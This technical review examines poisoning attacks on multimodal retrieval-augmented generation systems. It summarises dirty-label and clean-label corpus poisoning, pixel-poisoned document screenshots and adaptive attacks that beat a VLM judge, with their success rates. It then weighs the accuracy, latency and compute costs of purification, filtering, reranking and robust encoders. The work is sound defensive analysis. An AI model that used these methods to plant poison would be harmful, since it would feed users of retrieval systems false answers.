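# The utility cost of combining poisoning defenses in multimodal retrieval pipelines

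## What is a poisoned multimodal corpus, and what can defending it cost?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two steps. A search step fetches documents from an outside collection, called the corpus, and a language model then writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. This gives the model access to facts that its training did not cover. In multimodal RAG, the corpus, the question or both contain images as well as text, and the answer is written by a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images and text as input. *Ask in Any Modality* (Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 100 papers on such systems, with uses ranging from medical reports to video search.

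A poisoned corpus contains items that an attacker planted to change the system's answers. Many corpora draw on sites where strangers can post, such as Wikipedia, Reddit or shopping sites. A defense normally runs on every item or every query, attacked or not, so it has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. The system gets some questions wrong that it used to get right and misses some relevant documents, users wait longer, and the operator pays for more hardware. When several defenses share a pipeline, each works on the output of the one before it.

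### One question through the pipeline

*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who uploads a photograph of an airliner and asks, "Who is the developer of this aircraft?" The corpus consists of image-text pairs, one of which is a picture of a Boeing 707 with an encyclopedia paragraph about it.

Long before the user turns up, the operator has ingested the corpus. An encoder converts every pair into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content. The usual choice is an encoder in the style of CLIP, a model with one network for images and another for text, which its developers trained so that a picture and its description end up close together in the same vector space. The particular retriever in this example is CLIP-SF, from Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *UniIR*, which adds an item's image vector and text vector together to get a single vector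 per item. It treats the query the same way. Write *a* for the vector of the user's photograph, *b* for the vector of the question, *u* for the vector of an item's image and *v* for the vector of its text. The similarity score is then

s = (a + b) · (u + v) = a·u + b·v + a·v + b·u

where the dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The score rises when the vectors point the same way. Wei and colleagues allow a separate weight on each of the four vectors and set all the weights to 1 by default; Liu and colleagues' retriever also normalises the vectors, so that length plays no part. Written out, the score compares picture with picture, text with text, and each with the other. The Boeing 707 entry does well mainly because its photograph resembles the user's and because its paragraph is about an aircraft.

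The sum u + v does not depend on the query, so the system computes it once for each item, when the item is added, and stores it in an index. For each query, the system computes a + b, searches the index for the k items with the highest scores (the top-k), and runs all the later steps. Kuru and Keskin (2026), in *Evaluating Modern RAG*, timed both stages on a single H100 GPU. On a set of IBM financial reports, a visual pipeline with one vector per page took 6.41 seconds on average for indexing, including 5.69 seconds writing to the database, and 0.60 seconds to embed a query and search. A second visual pipeline, which kept many vectors per page and compared them all at query time, had almost the same indexing time but took 27.39 seconds per query.

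Some pipelines add a reranking step after the search, in which a second model rescores and reorders the retrieved items. *MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) includes such a step. The retriever passes on five candidates, a VLM judges whether each image is relevant, and the system keeps the one or two pairs for which the VLM assigned the highest probability to "Yes". Liu and colleagues' pipeline has no reranking step. It puts the top three pairs directly into the prompt, followed by the user's photograph and question. The VLM then generates an answer, which names Boeing when the Boeing 707 entry is in the prompt.

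### How a planted item takes over the answer

Suppose the attacker wants the answer to be "Aerovision Industries", a company that does not exist. A planted item must first be retrieved, which Liu and colleagues formalise as being more similar to the query than any clean item. It must also make a VLM reply "Aerovision Industries" when the VLM receives only the question and that item.

Most simple attacks fail the retrieval condition. Liu and colleagues planted false but otherwise ordinary image-text pairs, without trying to raise their similarity scores, and got the attacker's answer 2% of the time. An adapted version of PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on text-only systems, never produced the attacker's answer, because a search that uses both images and text rarely retrieved its items.

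Their own attack assumes an adversary who chooses the target questions and false answers beforehand and can add pairs to the corpus but cannot change or delete existing ones. The adversary doesn't know what else the corpus holds or which VLM the system uses. The dirty-label version of the attack needs no access to the retriever. It attaches the false text to the user's own query image, so that a photograph of a Boeing is paired with a paragraph about Aerovision. This maximizes a·u, but a moderator who compared the picture with the text could spot the mismatch. The clean-label version uses an image that fits the false text, with small pixel changes that pull its embedding towards the query's. A human reviewer would probably let it through, but the attacker needs full knowledge of the retriever to compute the pixel changes, and a defense can try to remove them.

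Both versions assume that the attacker has the exact photograph the user will submit. That seems reasonable for a product picture copied from a website, but it is a strong assumption for a snapshot from someone's phone. The success rates below depend on this assumption.

Liu and colleagues took 50 target questions from InfoSeek, a benchmark with a corpus of 481,782 image-text pairs, and planted five pairs per question. Averaged over eight VLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the dirty-label attack produced the attacker's answer 98% of the time and the clean-label attack 90% of the time. The share of correct answers fell from 94% to 2% under the dirty-label attack and 6% under the clean-label attack. The 250 planted pairs made up only about 0.05% of the corpus, but in the dirty-label tests they filled the top-3 results for their questions, so the Boeing entry never reached the VLM.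 The retrieved poison share, meaning the fraction of the top-k that is poisoned, was therefore 100%. Because the two percentages can differ this much, a "poisoning rate" is ambiguous unless the paper says what it is a fraction of. When the researchers retrieved more items than they had planted for each question, the clean-label attack became much less effective, while the dirty-label attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

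The 50 questions were unusually easy for the retriever. Without an attack, the right item appeared in the top three for all of them. Wei and colleagues, who tested CLIP-SF on the full InfoSeek test set with a corpus of the same size, found a relevant item in the top five for only 48.9% of questions. The easy questions probably don't exaggerate the attack's success, since poison should outrank a weak match more easily than a strong one. But the 94% starting accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary traffic, and any drop from that baseline caused by a defense may not carry over either.

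Other attacks relax some assumptions. Ha and colleagues study users who type a question without uploading an image. Their "localized" attack plants one pair per target question. Their "globalized" attack targets all questions at once, and with full access to the retriever, reranker and generator, a single planted pair drove accuracy as low as 0%. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also drops the fixed list of target queries. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the falsehood only in the image, leaving captions and metadata unchanged, and report success rates of 40% to 65% against corpora of 30,000 entries. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) reports success of up to 91% by changing only the metadata, which a defense that inspects only pixels can't detect.

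### Where the defenses sit

Most defenses belong to one of four families, and each family has its natural place on the pipeline.

Purification transforms an image to remove adversarial perturbations before the encoder or the VLM receives it, for instance by blurring fine detail and having a diffusion model (an image generator) restore it. It usually runs on the whole corpus at ingestion, though an operator could purify only the images that a search returns. Filtering scores items for signs of tampering, such as a caption that does not fit its picture, and removes suspicious ones, either at ingestion or after retrieval. Reranking, when used as a defense, rescores the retrieved items with a second model, so that an item with an artificially high similarity score can still drop out. Aggregation comes last. The VLM answers separately from each retrieved item or from small groups of items, and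 the system combines the answers, perhaps by majority vote, so that a few poisoned items cannot decide the result.

Each of these defenses also affects clean material. A purifier alters clean photographs along with doctored ones, and may smooth away the details that the question is about. A filter deletes some good items by mistake, and a reranker can push the right item below the cutoff. Aggregation separates documents that the VLM may need to see together. No family of defenses stops every attack, either. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, purification worked far better against the clean-label attack than against the dirty-label one, as expected, since the dirty-label image is an unaltered photograph. A majority vote fails if every retrieved item is poisoned.

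A few proposals fall outside the four families. *DSPrompt* (2026) changes the retriever's behaviour by adding learned parameters that total under 1% of the encoder's size, and it needs no detector or reranker. Such a defense adds little or no computation per query, but it still changes which items the retriever returns for clean queries.

### Four costs, and what each one measures

The first loss that users notice from a defense is in clean accuracy, the share of queries that the system answers correctly when the corpus holds no poison. This loss is the difference, in percentage points, between clean accuracy with the defense off and with it on, measured on the same questions.

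Papers on poisoning tend to report other metrics first. Accuracy under attack is the share of targeted queries that the system still answers correctly with poison in the corpus. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted queries for which it gives the attacker's answer. Liu and colleagues call this ASR-G, for generation, and also report ASR-R, for retrieval, which measures how much of the top-k the poison occupies. Accuracy under attack and ASR need not add up to 100%, because a system can also give a third answer or decline to answer. A defense that made the VLM refuse every question would reduce ASR to zero but make the system useless.

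Accuracy under attack looks like a reasonable summary of a defense, since it falls both when poison gets through and when good evidence gets lost. It cannot replace clean accuracy. The figures in this table are invented:

| System | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy | Correct answers lost per 1,000 unattacked queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4% | 90% | 0 |
| Filter A | 72% | 88% | 20 |
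| Filter B | 72% | 74% | 160 |
| Retrieval switched off | 45% | 45% | 450 |

The two filters have the same accuracy under attack, but Filter B loses eight times as many good answers. The bottom row shows the extreme case, in which retrieval is switched off. A VLM that answers from memory alone is immune to a poisoned corpus, so accuracy under attack rises from 4% to 45%. If a paper reported only that result, switching off retrieval would look like a respectable defense, even though it removes half of what the system could do.

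Recall@k, the share of a query's relevant items that appear in the top k results, shows a loss of evidence that accuracy can hide. If a filter deletes the Boeing 707 entry, a VLM that already recognises the plane will still answer correctly, and clean accuracy will not change. The damage shows up later, on a question about something obscure. To avoid this problem, Ha and colleagues discarded every question that either of two VLMs could answer without retrieval, which left 125 of 229 questions from one benchmark and 1,261 of 2,511 from another. Losing evidence is much more likely to cause a wrong answer on questions screened this way.

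Ha and colleagues measure recall as the fraction of relevant items that the system retrieves, while Liu and colleagues count a query as a success if its matching item is in the top k. The two measures agree when each query has one relevant item. If a query has two relevant items and the system retrieves one, it scores 50% on the fractional measure but 100% on a measure that requires only at least one relevant item.

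Latency is the time a user waits for a response. An average describes it poorly because some queries take much longer than the rest. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) reports a median latency of 4.00 seconds, a mean of 5.40 and a maximum of 49.97 for a text-only RAG system. A report of how a defense affects latency therefore needs both the median and a figure for slow queries, such as the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of queries finish. A defense that calls an extra model only on suspicious items may leave the median unchanged but make the slowest queries slower.

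The relative slowdown also depends on which stages are timed. In a text-only test in *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a reranker raised retrieval time from 0.03 to 0.88 seconds per query, a 29-fold slowdown. The same delay would add roughly a fifth to the time for a complete answer in the system above, which takes about four seconds, though comparing two different systems gives only a rough estimate. In multimodal tests, *Loud and Clear* (2026) finds that median generation latency rises as the VLM receives more visual tokens (the units into which it breaks an image), while the gain in accuracy shrinks. Those timings include preprocessing, queueing and generation, but not the search.

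Compute is all the work the hardware does, including work that no user waits for. For steps at ingestion, the natural unit is GPU-seconds per item. If a purifier takes one GPU-second per image, processing a corpus of 480,000 images once takes about 133 GPU-hours. That averages 0.48 GPU-seconds per query over a million queries and 0.048 over ten million, so a purifier that is practical for a busy service may be impractical for a small archive with few queries. If the corpus turns over quickly, the purifier also has to keep processing new images.

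Steps at query time are best measured in model calls and tokens per query. *FARSIQA* (2025), on a text-only question-answering system, models total time as mN + hC + R, where N is the number of input and output tokens, C the number of model calls, m the time per token, h the overhead per call and R a constant for retrieval. In that system, model computation took about 84% of the time and retrieval about 4%. A reranker that scores five image-text pairs one at a time adds five calls, plus the tokens of five images. Answering separately from three retrieved items replaces one call with three, each of which includes the user's photograph and question. An operator can run such calls in parallel to avoid much of the delay, but total compute stays the same, so latency and compute need separate columns.

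### What a filter's threshold decides

A filter gives each item a suspicion score and removes items whose score reaches a chosen threshold, called the filter's operating point. The threshold determines the false-positive rate (the share of clean items removed) and the miss rate (the share of poisoned items kept). A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false-positive rate.

A filter with a 5% false-positive rate, applied to the InfoSeek corpus at ingestion, would delete about 24,000 clean pairs to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. If the deletions are random, a question with one relevant item has a 5% chance of losing it, and a question that needs two items has nearly a 10% chance of losing at least one. A corpus that repeats its facts in many places will lose less information.

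A defense can reduce utility without providing any protection. Ha and colleagues set two multimodal filters to a 5% false-positive rate on clean data and tested them against their own attacks. The first flagged items whose image and caption had dissimilar CLIP embeddings, and it caught none of the poison. The second combined a check for odd text with a check for image perturbations, and it caught between 3.2% and 10.4%, depending on the attack. Removing items at random at the same rate would catch 5%. The image-caption check did worse than chance because these attacks produce images and captions whose CLIP embeddings match more closely than those of many clean items.

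Papers on detection often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks items across all possible thresholds, but an operator has to run the detector at a single threshold.

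Two hypothetical detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.95, can perform very differently at the same false-positive rate. Detector A ranks 90% of poisoned items above every clean item and the other 10% randomly among the clean items. Detector B ranks every poisoned item above 95% of clean items but below the remaining 5%, which might be odd scans or badly captioned photographs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Detector A catches about 90% of the poison and Detector B catches none. At a rate just above 5%, Detector B catches all of it, while Detector A still misses nearly a tenth. Someone who knew only the AUROC could not tell which detector to deploy, how many clean documents it would remove, or how much poison would remain. A published false-positive rate also holds only for the clean data on which the researchers set the threshold, and the rate will be higher in a corpus with more odd scans.

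## What does it cost to purify images or search by one modality?

Purification is meant to remove the pixel changes that the clean-label attack relies on. Liu and colleagues tested Zero-shot Image Purification, a backdoor defense that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023. It first applies a linear transformation to suppress the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to restore the image's content.

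### How a purifier works, and why it changes clean pictures

Averaging is a simple example of such a transformation. Write *x* for a clean image, *δ* for the attacker's changes and *A* for the operation that replaces every block of 4 × 4 pixels with its mean. Because *A* is linear,

A(x + δ) = Ax + Aδ

so the picture and the perturbation each shrink to their own averages. Liu and colleagues' attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255 of the full brightness range, or about 13%. If the changes within a block go up and down at random, averaging 16 of them leaves a typical change of about 8/255. Sky and bare fuselage survive the averaging almost intact, since neighbouring pixels there are nearly equal anyway. A registration number painted on the tail does not.

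The diffusion model then puts detail back. It has learned to remove random noise added to photographs, so it can turn pure noise into a realistic picture over many small steps. A typical purifier steers those steps so that averaging the output again would give *Ax*. Many pictures meet that condition, and the model produces one that looks plausible given its training photographs. The attacker's pattern looks like nothing in those photographs, so the model usually doesn't restore it, but it may not restore the true registration number either.

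Nothing in this procedure checks whether a picture contains a perturbation. Clean photographs go through the same blurring and reconstruction and come out with slightly different embeddings. If purification moves an image's vector from *u* to *u′*, then (leaving normalisation aside) the item's similarity score changes by

(a + b) · (u′ − u)

where *a* and *b* are still the vectors of the user's photograph and question. A shift that all images share changes every score equally and leaves the ranking alone. The part of the shift that varies from image to image can reorder the results, and it will do so wherever it exceeds the gap between two items. Those gaps are small in a corpus that has entries for both the Boeing 707 and its near-twin, the 720.

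### What purification cost on OVEN

Liu and colleagues ran the purifier on the images they had planted and on all 335,135 images in OVEN, a multimodal benchmark in which the system must match a photograph to the right Wikipedia entity. Clean accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.70, a net loss of six correct answers on 50 test questions. The retriever had found the right item for all 50 before purification, so the loss could come from items that dropped out of the top three or from pictures that the VLM could no longer read properly, but the accuracy figure does not separate the two.

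Purification worked well against the clean-label attack. It cut the poison's share of the top-3 places by 0.65 and the attack success rate (ASR) by 0.66, to roughly 0.22. Probably no purifier could do much better. In a separate experiment without a purifier, Liu and colleagues planted the same pairs without the pixel changes, and the VLM still gave the attacker's answer to 22% of the questions. The planted text opens with the user's own question, which helps it rank highly whatever the picture looks like. After purification, accuracy under attack was still 0.20 below its original level, and the purifier's own damage to clean images could account for more than half of that gap.

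Against the dirty-label attack, whose images have no perturbation to remove, ASR fell by only 0.04. The poison nevertheless lost more than a quarter of its places in the top three, which suggests that purification moved the embeddings of ordinary photographs far enough to change rankings. Enough poison remained to mislead the VLM. Liang and colleagues' attack puts a falsehood in the image's visible content and also needs no model-specific perturbation, so purification would probably leave it intact.

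The attackers in these tests also did not know about the purifier. An adaptive attacker could run the purifier while designing the perturbation and keep only the changes that survive it. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on a multimodal system that retrieves images of document pages. In one of the defenses it tested, a VLM judged the relevance of the retrieved page and the quality of the answer. With one judge model, training the targeted attack against that judge raised the attack's average scores from at most 0.03 to 1.00. The paper did not test purification, but the 0.66 drop on OVEN is best read as the protection against an attacker who isn't expecting a purifier.

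Purifying the images took about 23 hours on four A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. That is about 92 GPU-hours, or 0.99 GPU-seconds per image. The operator also has to compute new embeddings for the purified images and rebuild the index.

### Purify the corpus, the new items or the search results?

Purifying the whole corpus once, before the first query, adds no delay for users. But it risks damaging every clean image, including the great majority that few users will ever retrieve.

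A growing corpus also needs purification at upload. At 0.99 GPU-seconds per image, 10,000 new images a day would take about 2.7 GPU-hours, and a single A100 could keep up with roughly 87,000 a day. New items would appear in search results slightly later. An operator who trusts the existing corpus might purify only new uploads, which saves the initial 92 GPU-hours but leaves purified and unpurified images in the same index. Any shift in similarity scores that purified images share would then no longer cancel out in the rankings. If purification lowers scores on average, legitimate new images will rank below equally relevant old ones. If it raises them, the newest images, which the operator trusts least, will rank higher than they should.

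Purifying only the images that a search returns takes about three GPU-seconds per query with three results, and total compute stays below that of a full OVEN run until the system has answered around 112,000 queries. But by then the search has already used the poisoned embeddings. In the clean-label attack, the pixel changes affect retrieval and the false answer is in the text, so purifying the image afterwards would leave the false answer in the prompt. Purifying after retrieval makes more sense against pixel changes that steer the VLM itself, which Shereen and colleagues' attack also uses.

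To repair the ranking, the system would have to fetch a larger pool, purify every image in it, compute new embeddings and sort the pool again. The user would have to wait for all of these steps. A pool of 20 takes about 20 GPU-seconds per query, so total compute would exceed that of the full OVEN run after fewer than 17,000 queries. Purifying the 20 images on 20 GPUs would shorten the delay, though perhaps not to one second, because 0.99 seconds is an average over a bulk job and a single image may take longer from start to finish. Storing each purified image for reuse would help where the same items are retrieved repeatedly, and it would cap total compute at the amount needed to purify the corpus once.

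### Searching with only the photograph or only the question

Liu and colleagues also tried to weaken the attack by changing the search. Their poison works best when the retriever compares the user's photograph and question jointly against each stored image-text pair. They therefore searched the same stored pairs with the photograph alone, with the question alone, and with each separately before merging the two lists of results. They tested each method on 20 InfoSeek questions and retrieved three items per search, which gave six items in the merged version.

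| What the retriever searches with | Clean accuracy | ASR, clean-label attack | ASR, dirty-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and question together | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Photograph only | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Question only | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Both separately, lists merged | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Searching with the photograph alone lowered clean accuracy by 60 percentage points, from 19 of 20 questions correct with the normal search to 7. It reduced ASR by 35 points for the clean-label attack and 15 for the dirty-label attack. Searching with the question alone lowered clean accuracy by 80 points, to 3 correct, and reduced ASR by 20 and 60 points respectively. Merging the result lists lowered clean accuracy by 35 points, to 12 correct, and reduced ASR by 30 and 15 points. The exact gaps are uncertain with so few questions, but a drop from 19 to 3 is hard to attribute to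 chance.

These losses follow from the similarity score, which for a joint search is (a + b) · (u + v), where *a* and *b* are the vectors of the user's photograph and question, and *u* and *v* are the vectors of an item's image and text. A search with the question alone drops *a* and leaves b · u + b · v. "Who is the developer of this aircraft?" then matches the entry for the Boeing 707 about as well as it matches hundreds of other aircraft entries, because only the photograph shows which aircraft the user means. A search with the photograph alone drops *b* and leaves a · u + a · v. This search can find similar aircraft, but its score doesn't reflect whether the question is about the aircraft or, say, the airport behind it.

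The same formula explains most of the pattern in the attack results. The dirty-label poison contains the user's own photograph, so it still filled 93% of the top-3 places when the retriever searched with the photograph. It filled only 30% when the retriever searched with the question alone. The clean-label poison filled 57% in the question-only search, which may be because the attacker tunes its pixels against the photograph and the question together, pulling the picture's embedding towards the question as well.

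Merging the results of separate searches loses items that match both the image and the text fairly well. Suppose the right entry scores 0.8 against the photograph and 0.8 against the question. Three look-alike aircraft score 0.9 against the photograph and 0.3 against the question, and three passages about aircraft developers score the reverse. If the joint score were the sum, the right entry would rank first, with 1.6 against 1.2. In separate searches it comes fourth both times, so it misses both top-three lists. Merging also needs two searches per query, and the VLM has to read six retrieved pairs instead of three.

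Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off on OVEN. Searching with the question alone reduced ASR to around 0.20 for both attacks, but clean accuracy was nearly zero. Of the three alternatives, merging preserved the most accuracy but also retrieved the most poison. Purification seems to preserve utility much better than any of these, with a loss of 12 points on OVEN. However, only the question-only search did much against dirty-label poison.

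### Cheaper transformations, and pages of small text

The diffusion model takes up most of a purifier's running time. JPEG compression, resizing and smoothing also suppress fine pixel patterns, and they run much faster because they don't try to restore detail. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per image, one processor core could treat all of OVEN in under an hour. However, we found no 2025 or 2026 study that measures these transformations on a poisoned image corpus, so we don't know how much protection they would give here or how they would affect clean accuracy. Shereen and colleagues write that the literature lacks specialised defenses for poisoned document images, and the defenses they borrowed (retrieving more pages, a VLM judge and paraphrasing the query) do not alter the images.

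The gap matters most for systems that index each page of a document as a screenshot. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, planted a single altered screenshot in a corpus of about 1.2 million Wikipedia pages. It reached the top ten for 41.9% of unseen test queries with the retriever DSE and 26.4% with ColPali. When they aimed a screenshot at a known group of ten similar queries, it ranked first every time. One of their attacks shrinks the page and changes only the margin around it. Cropping the margin should defeat that attack with little effect on clean pages, but not their other attacks, which put the changes among the words.

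Averaging is riskier for such pages than for photographs. The strokes of small print may be only one or two pixels wide, so a 4 × 4 average blurs the letters along with the perturbation. The diffusion model then reconstructs the text from the blurred image and may produce plausible but wrong characters. Such an error rarely matters in a detail like a rivet on an aircraft, but a wrong digit in a financial table changes the answer.

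The closest measurements concern accidental damage to images. *RobustVisRAG* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took page images from seven kinds of document, including charts, slides and forms, and applied one of 12 synthetic degradations at random, such as blur, noise, reduced resolution or a change in brightness. It measured retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right page comes first, 1/2 when it comes second and so on, with 0 beyond tenth place. The unmodified retriever's score fell from 77.57% on clean pages to 65.96% on degraded ones.

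Even when the VLM was given the correct page directly, which removes retrieval errors, its accuracy dropped from 63.36% to 51.52% on degraded pages. Degraded pages are therefore both harder to find and harder to read. Retrieval scores fell more in pipelines that first convert the page to text, with one such system dropping from 74.94 to 48.54. The test mixed many kinds and strengths of damage, so these numbers don't measure the loss from mild smoothing, but an operator who blurs pages to remove poison should expect losses of the same kind.

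Restoring the pages did not reliably help. When Chen and colleagues ran an image-restoration model before the usual pipeline, the retrieval score was 77.78 on clean pages and 66.49 on synthetically degraded ones, almost the same as without restoration. On real printed pages that the researchers had photographed in conditions such as poor light or shadow, restoration lowered the retrieval score from 56.47 to 53.59 and the share of correct answers from 42.99% to 40.42%. The clean-page result is mildly encouraging for purification, since it shows that a restoration model can process clean pages without much harm, but a purifier also removes detail from every page before restoring it.

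### Encoders that resist perturbations

An operator can also leave the images alone and replace the encoder with one that small pixel changes barely affect. Developers produce such encoders by adversarial training, in which they search for the most damaging perturbation of each training image and teach the encoder to withstand it. FARE, a method that needs no labels, compares the new encoder *f* with the original encoder *f₀* and minimises

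max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

where the maximum runs over all perturbations *δ* up to a fixed size. Since "no perturbation" is one of the options, a small maximum also keeps f(x) close to f₀(x). The training therefore limits how far clean embeddings can drift, which no step of purification does directly. *DSPrompt* likewise hardens the retriever, but it adds learned prompts and leaves the original weights frozen.

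The reported losses on clean retrieval are small for this kind of training, though none of the tests used a poisoned corpus. *RobustVisRAG* has the most direct comparison for document pages. A retriever fine-tuned with FARE scored 78.42 on clean pages, against 78.39 for the same retriever with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of clean and degraded pages. The FARE version was ahead by 0.42 points on degraded pages and by 1.14 on photographed ones. The training seems to have done little harm to the retrieval of small text. *RobustVisRAG* did not test attacks on the retriever, however, so its results don't measure how much protection the training provides.

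For natural images, *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares encoders on image-to-image retrieval. Ordinary CLIP models gave the best results on clean images but had no robustness under attack. Robust models trained without labels came close to the original CLIP in some cases, while those trained with labels did much worse on clean images. A likely reason is that training on class labels teaches an encoder to recognise an aircraft but does little to teach it to distinguish one model of aircraft from another. For text-to-image search, *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that CLIP models hardened against changes to both images and text lost a little clean performance on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The attack in that test altered one or two characters of the query, so the result shows little about poisoned images.

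Switching to a more robust retriever can also improve accuracy. In Shereen and colleagues' tests on 1,000 document pages, CLIP ranked a correct page first for 21% of queries when there was no attack, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME, which were both trained on documents. An attack designed to affect every query put its poisoned page first for at least 90% of queries with CLIP and for none with ColPali or GME. But when the attack targeted a single query and the attacker had full knowledge of the models, the poisoned page came first in 40% to 80% of runs with ColPali and GME.

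Replacing the encoder requires re-embedding the whole corpus, because the stored vectors of poisoned images still contain the effect of the perturbation. An adversarially trained encoder then takes no longer per query than the original, since only its weights have changed. It is uncertain how well it would resist Liu and colleagues' attack. Chen and colleagues caution that methods like FARE improve resistance only to small pixel perturbations, and the clean-label attack in its standard form allows changes of up to 32/255. Lowering that limit to 8/255 weakened the attack, but with an ordinary encoder it still produced the attacker's answer for 64% of the OVEN questions. Dirty-label poison would get past a robust encoder for the same reason it gets past a purifier.

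## What do reranking and filtering cost?

The dirty-label attack gets past a purifier, but its pictures don't match their text. A reranker can compare each picture with its text and move mismatched pairs down the list, and a filter can delete them. However, the reranker can also wrongly demote clean pairs, and the filter can wrongly delete them.

### Does the text fit the picture?

RoCLIP is a 2023 method for training an encoder on captioned images, some of which may be poisoned. It matches each image with the most similar caption available instead of its own caption. *DSPrompt* uses the same matching to rerank retrieved results in multimodal pipelines.

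Write uᵢ for the vector of item i's image and vⱼ for the vector of item j's text. The reranker looks for the text that makes uᵢ · vⱼ as large as possible. A simple way to use the result is to subtract a penalty from the item's similarity score sᵢ:

sᵢ′ = sᵢ − w × (maxⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ − uᵢ · vᵢ)

where *w* sets how much consistency counts. The penalty is zero if the item's own text is the best match. The Aerovision paragraph fits a Boeing photograph less well than the real encyclopedia paragraph does, so the planted pair loses points. A clean pair can lose points too. A photograph of a Boeing 720 may match the paragraph about the 707 slightly better than its own.

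This check takes longer as the number of candidates grows. The index described earlier stores only the sum u + v for each item, and the system can't recover the two vectors from their sum. It has to encode every candidate's image and text again, unless the operator also stores the separate vectors. Comparing every image with every text in a pool of 64 takes 4,096 dot products, but those are quick. Most of the added time probably comes from encoding, and that time grows in proportion to the size of the pool.

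*DSPrompt* timed RoCLIP-style reranking on Places365, a set of photographs labelled by type of scene, with about two million image-text pairs to search. The undefended system averaged 3.60 seconds per query, and adding the reranker with a matching pool of 64 raised the average to 11.06 seconds. Both systems called the VLM once per query, so the reranker probably accounts for most of the extra 7.46 seconds. If that time is proportional to the pool size, each candidate adds about 0.12 seconds, and a pool of 20 would add about 2.3 seconds.

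The reranker reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on Places365 from 81% to 26%. That attack was hard because its designers tuned each planted image to match its own planted text better than any other. Against the clean-label attack on InfoSeek, ASR fell only from 60% to 58%.

The paper's own defense is the hardened retriever mentioned earlier. Its learned parts are soft prompts, which are short sequences of vectors in every layer of the encoder. During training, a simulated attacker keeps producing new poison against the current prompts, and the retriever learns to rank that poison lower. A penalty on the distance between old and new embeddings limits how far clean items drift. A query took 6.67 seconds with this retriever.

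That is 3.07 seconds more than the undefended system, which is hard to explain because the prompts are small and the operator can embed the whole corpus in advance, leaving only the query to encode. The paper describes re-embedding documents at inference, so the timing may include work that a precomputed index would avoid.

### How much utility did the hardened retriever keep?

*DSPrompt* describes its retrieval utility as "near-lossless". It uses two measures to support this. Semantic Utility Fidelity (SUF) compares the top three results with and without the defense:

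SUF@3 = average over queries of (Σ cos(q, d) over the defended top 3) / (Σ cos(q, d) over the original top 3)

Here *q* and *d* are the vectors of the query and a retrieved item, and both sums use the original encoder. Task Fidelity (TF) is the share of queries for which the defended system's answer matches the one the same VLM gives from poison-free documents. The reference answer need not be correct.

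All the results below are multimodal. The last column gives the share of queries where at least one poisoned item still reached the hardened retriever's top three.

| Benchmark | SUF, RoCLIP reranking | SUF, hardened retriever | TF, no defense | TF, RoCLIP reranking | TF, hardened retriever | Queries with poison left, hardened retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 80.26% | 98.84% | 17.70% | 70.96% | 93.18% | 6.96% |
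| ImageNet | 73.23% | 99.23% | 39.84% | 60.10% | 95.40% | 5.40% |
| WebQA | 74.70% | 69.54% | 14.74% | 17.00% | 80.21% | 0.56% |
| InfoSeek | 74.70% | 92.88% | 30.00% | 56.00% | 70.00% | 18.00% |

SUF can be high even when the defense removes the evidence needed to answer the question. Suppose the original top three entries have similarities of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.80, and only the first, the Boeing 707 entry, answers the question. If the defense replaces it with a Boeing 720 entry at 0.79, SUF is still 2.39/2.42, or 98.8%, which is about the score on Places365.

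The WebQA result contradicts the "near-lossless" description more directly. Measured by the original encoder, the retrieved items were about 30% less similar to the query than before. Poison reached the top three for only 0.56% of WebQA queries, but 19.79% of answers failed to match the reference, so about 19% of answers changed even though the VLM had received no poison. This makes it less likely that the low SUF reflects better items that the old encoder had underrated, although some mismatches may be differences of wording, since WebQA answers are often full sentences.

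The same subtraction gives at least 12% for InfoSeek. It gives no lower bound above zero for Places365 and ImageNet, because there are fewer mismatches than queries with poison in the top three. The claim therefore holds up fairly well on the two sets built from image categories, where many items probably support the same answer, and poorly on the two question-answering sets. The training data may also matter, because the prompts were trained on 5,000 OVEN queries, which include a photograph, whereas WebQA queries are only text.

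RoCLIP reranking has the higher SUF on WebQA, but poisoned items stayed in its top three results for 83% of queries. These items are designed to be very similar to the query, so any that remained would have raised SUF if it was measured on the poisoned corpus. RoCLIP's figures are also identical for WebQA and InfoSeek, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Neither measure is accuracy on an unpoisoned corpus, which *DSPrompt* does not report. TF without a defense is only 17.70% on Places365, which shows that the corpus contained poison during the test. TF therefore mixes the damage from remaining poison with the damage from the defense.

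### Reranking can also improve clean accuracy

People usually add a reranker to get better answers, and if it succeeds, accuracy on unpoisoned data rises. *Purifying Multimodal Retrieval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FES-RAG, a system that selects parts of documents instead of whole ones. Despite the title, FES-RAG removes irrelevant material, not adversarial perturbations, and the paper's main tests involve no poison.

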